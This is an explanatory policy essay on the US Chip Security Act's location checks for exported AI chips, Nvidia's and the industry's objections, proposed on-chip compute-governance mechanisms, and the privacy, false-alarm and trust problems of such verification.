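The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act was not yet law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that day that the House could vote within the week.

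The defence bill would require companies to track their chips. It would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop the November rule.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would do little about chips smuggled into China before it took effect.

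The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure, if it could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The options included measuring signal delay, company attestations and inspections, which a data centre could choose if it keeps its machines offline for security. The Act as introduced would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

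This flexibility makes the Act easier to comply with, but its strength then depends on the Commerce Department. If the department accepted attestations alone, it would learn little more than it already could by asking companies. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the March text called for "periodic" inspections rather than unannounced ones. The department could fix both weaknesses when it writes the rules.

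The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, disputes this. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

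Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when reporters asked about the conversation, but other evidence supports his account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in. AI Frontiers reports that the chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmark servers, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware, the software built into them.

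The association was still right that nobody had tested such a system at the scale the Act requires. Besides using chips that can answer a signal, the system has to track resales, run landmark servers in many countries and investigate alerts. CSET recommends a trial period before BIS settles on a method, which would address this objection better than dropping the requirement.

Nvidia has publicly objected, calling for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that would limit what a chip can do. This answers the fear of remote shutdown, at least under this bill, but foreign customers may still distrust a chip that reports to an American company.

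Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the proposal was not viable and could do more harm than good, especially while the United States was negotiating AI deals with other governments. The Chinese government objected when Congress moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

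On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its own export-control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A voluntary programme could start sooner than a legal requirement, but Nvidia could end it, and other chipmakers would not have to follow.

### Controls built into chips

Some proposals go further and would have the chip itself measure or limit what its owner does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 ways of monitoring AI computing, verifying companies' claims or enforcing limits. Those closest to use rely on records and equipment that data centres already have:

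| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now where customers cooperate |
| Monitoring a site's power use | Usable now for rough detection |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Among the least mature |
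| Limits enforced by the chip | Among the least mature |

Counting operations on the chip would let a regulator check the training figures that developers now report themselves. The survey compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations, so this would be the cheapest option. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, not for producing evidence that a regulator could rely on against an uncooperative owner.
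- **Many small security blocks.** Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each check for a valid licence and reduce a usage allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. If one block failed, the others would still work, but no single barrier would protect them all.
- **A separate guarantee processor.** A second processor in a sealed enclosure would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but everything would depend on that one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

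The survey suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and a sealed processor for higher-stakes cases such as a treaty between rival states.

Neither of the purpose-built designs would be ready soon. The survey cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to be in use. If work began in December 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. At the lowest of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2 × 10^23 by mid-2032. A limit that seemed sensible when engineers designed the chip could be far too high by the time enough chips were in use, unless regulators could change it.

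Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would be much more powerful than a location report, because a chip without a valid licence might not work at all, but also much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia objects to.

### Privacy, reliability and trust

Signal delay reveals little private information, because it gives only a rough distance to a chip and doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. Customer checks are more intrusive, and spies and commercial rivals would want the records. Regulators can reduce this risk by leaving most records with the cloud companies and asking for details only when a customer is very large or they have a specific suspicion.

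Any automatic check will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 5 million exported chips report their location once a day and one check in a thousand fails because of a network fault. The system would produce 5,000 false alerts a day. Operators could remove most of them by repeating failed checks and looking for buildings where every chip has stopped reporting, since a network fault usually ends within hours while a smuggled cluster stays missing.

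A false alarm can do much more harm if the system disables chips automatically than if it only reports their location. When a network fault makes a chip miss a check, a report leads to a phone call or perhaps a visit, but an automatic shutdown could stop a hospital's computers. This is a strong reason to begin with reporting and have people make any decision to cut off a user.

Foreign buyers also have to trust whoever runs the system. A Brazilian ministry may accept that its chips should stay in Brazil but still worry that the US government could later use the system to pressure it. An independent operator would help, though BIS would certify that operator and could still write new rules. Some proposed guarantee processors would use open-source security designs so that outside engineers could examine how they work.

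The survey argues that hardware used for checks between rival governments doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. It compares these checks to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals on nuclear equipment. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows inspectors if somebody has.
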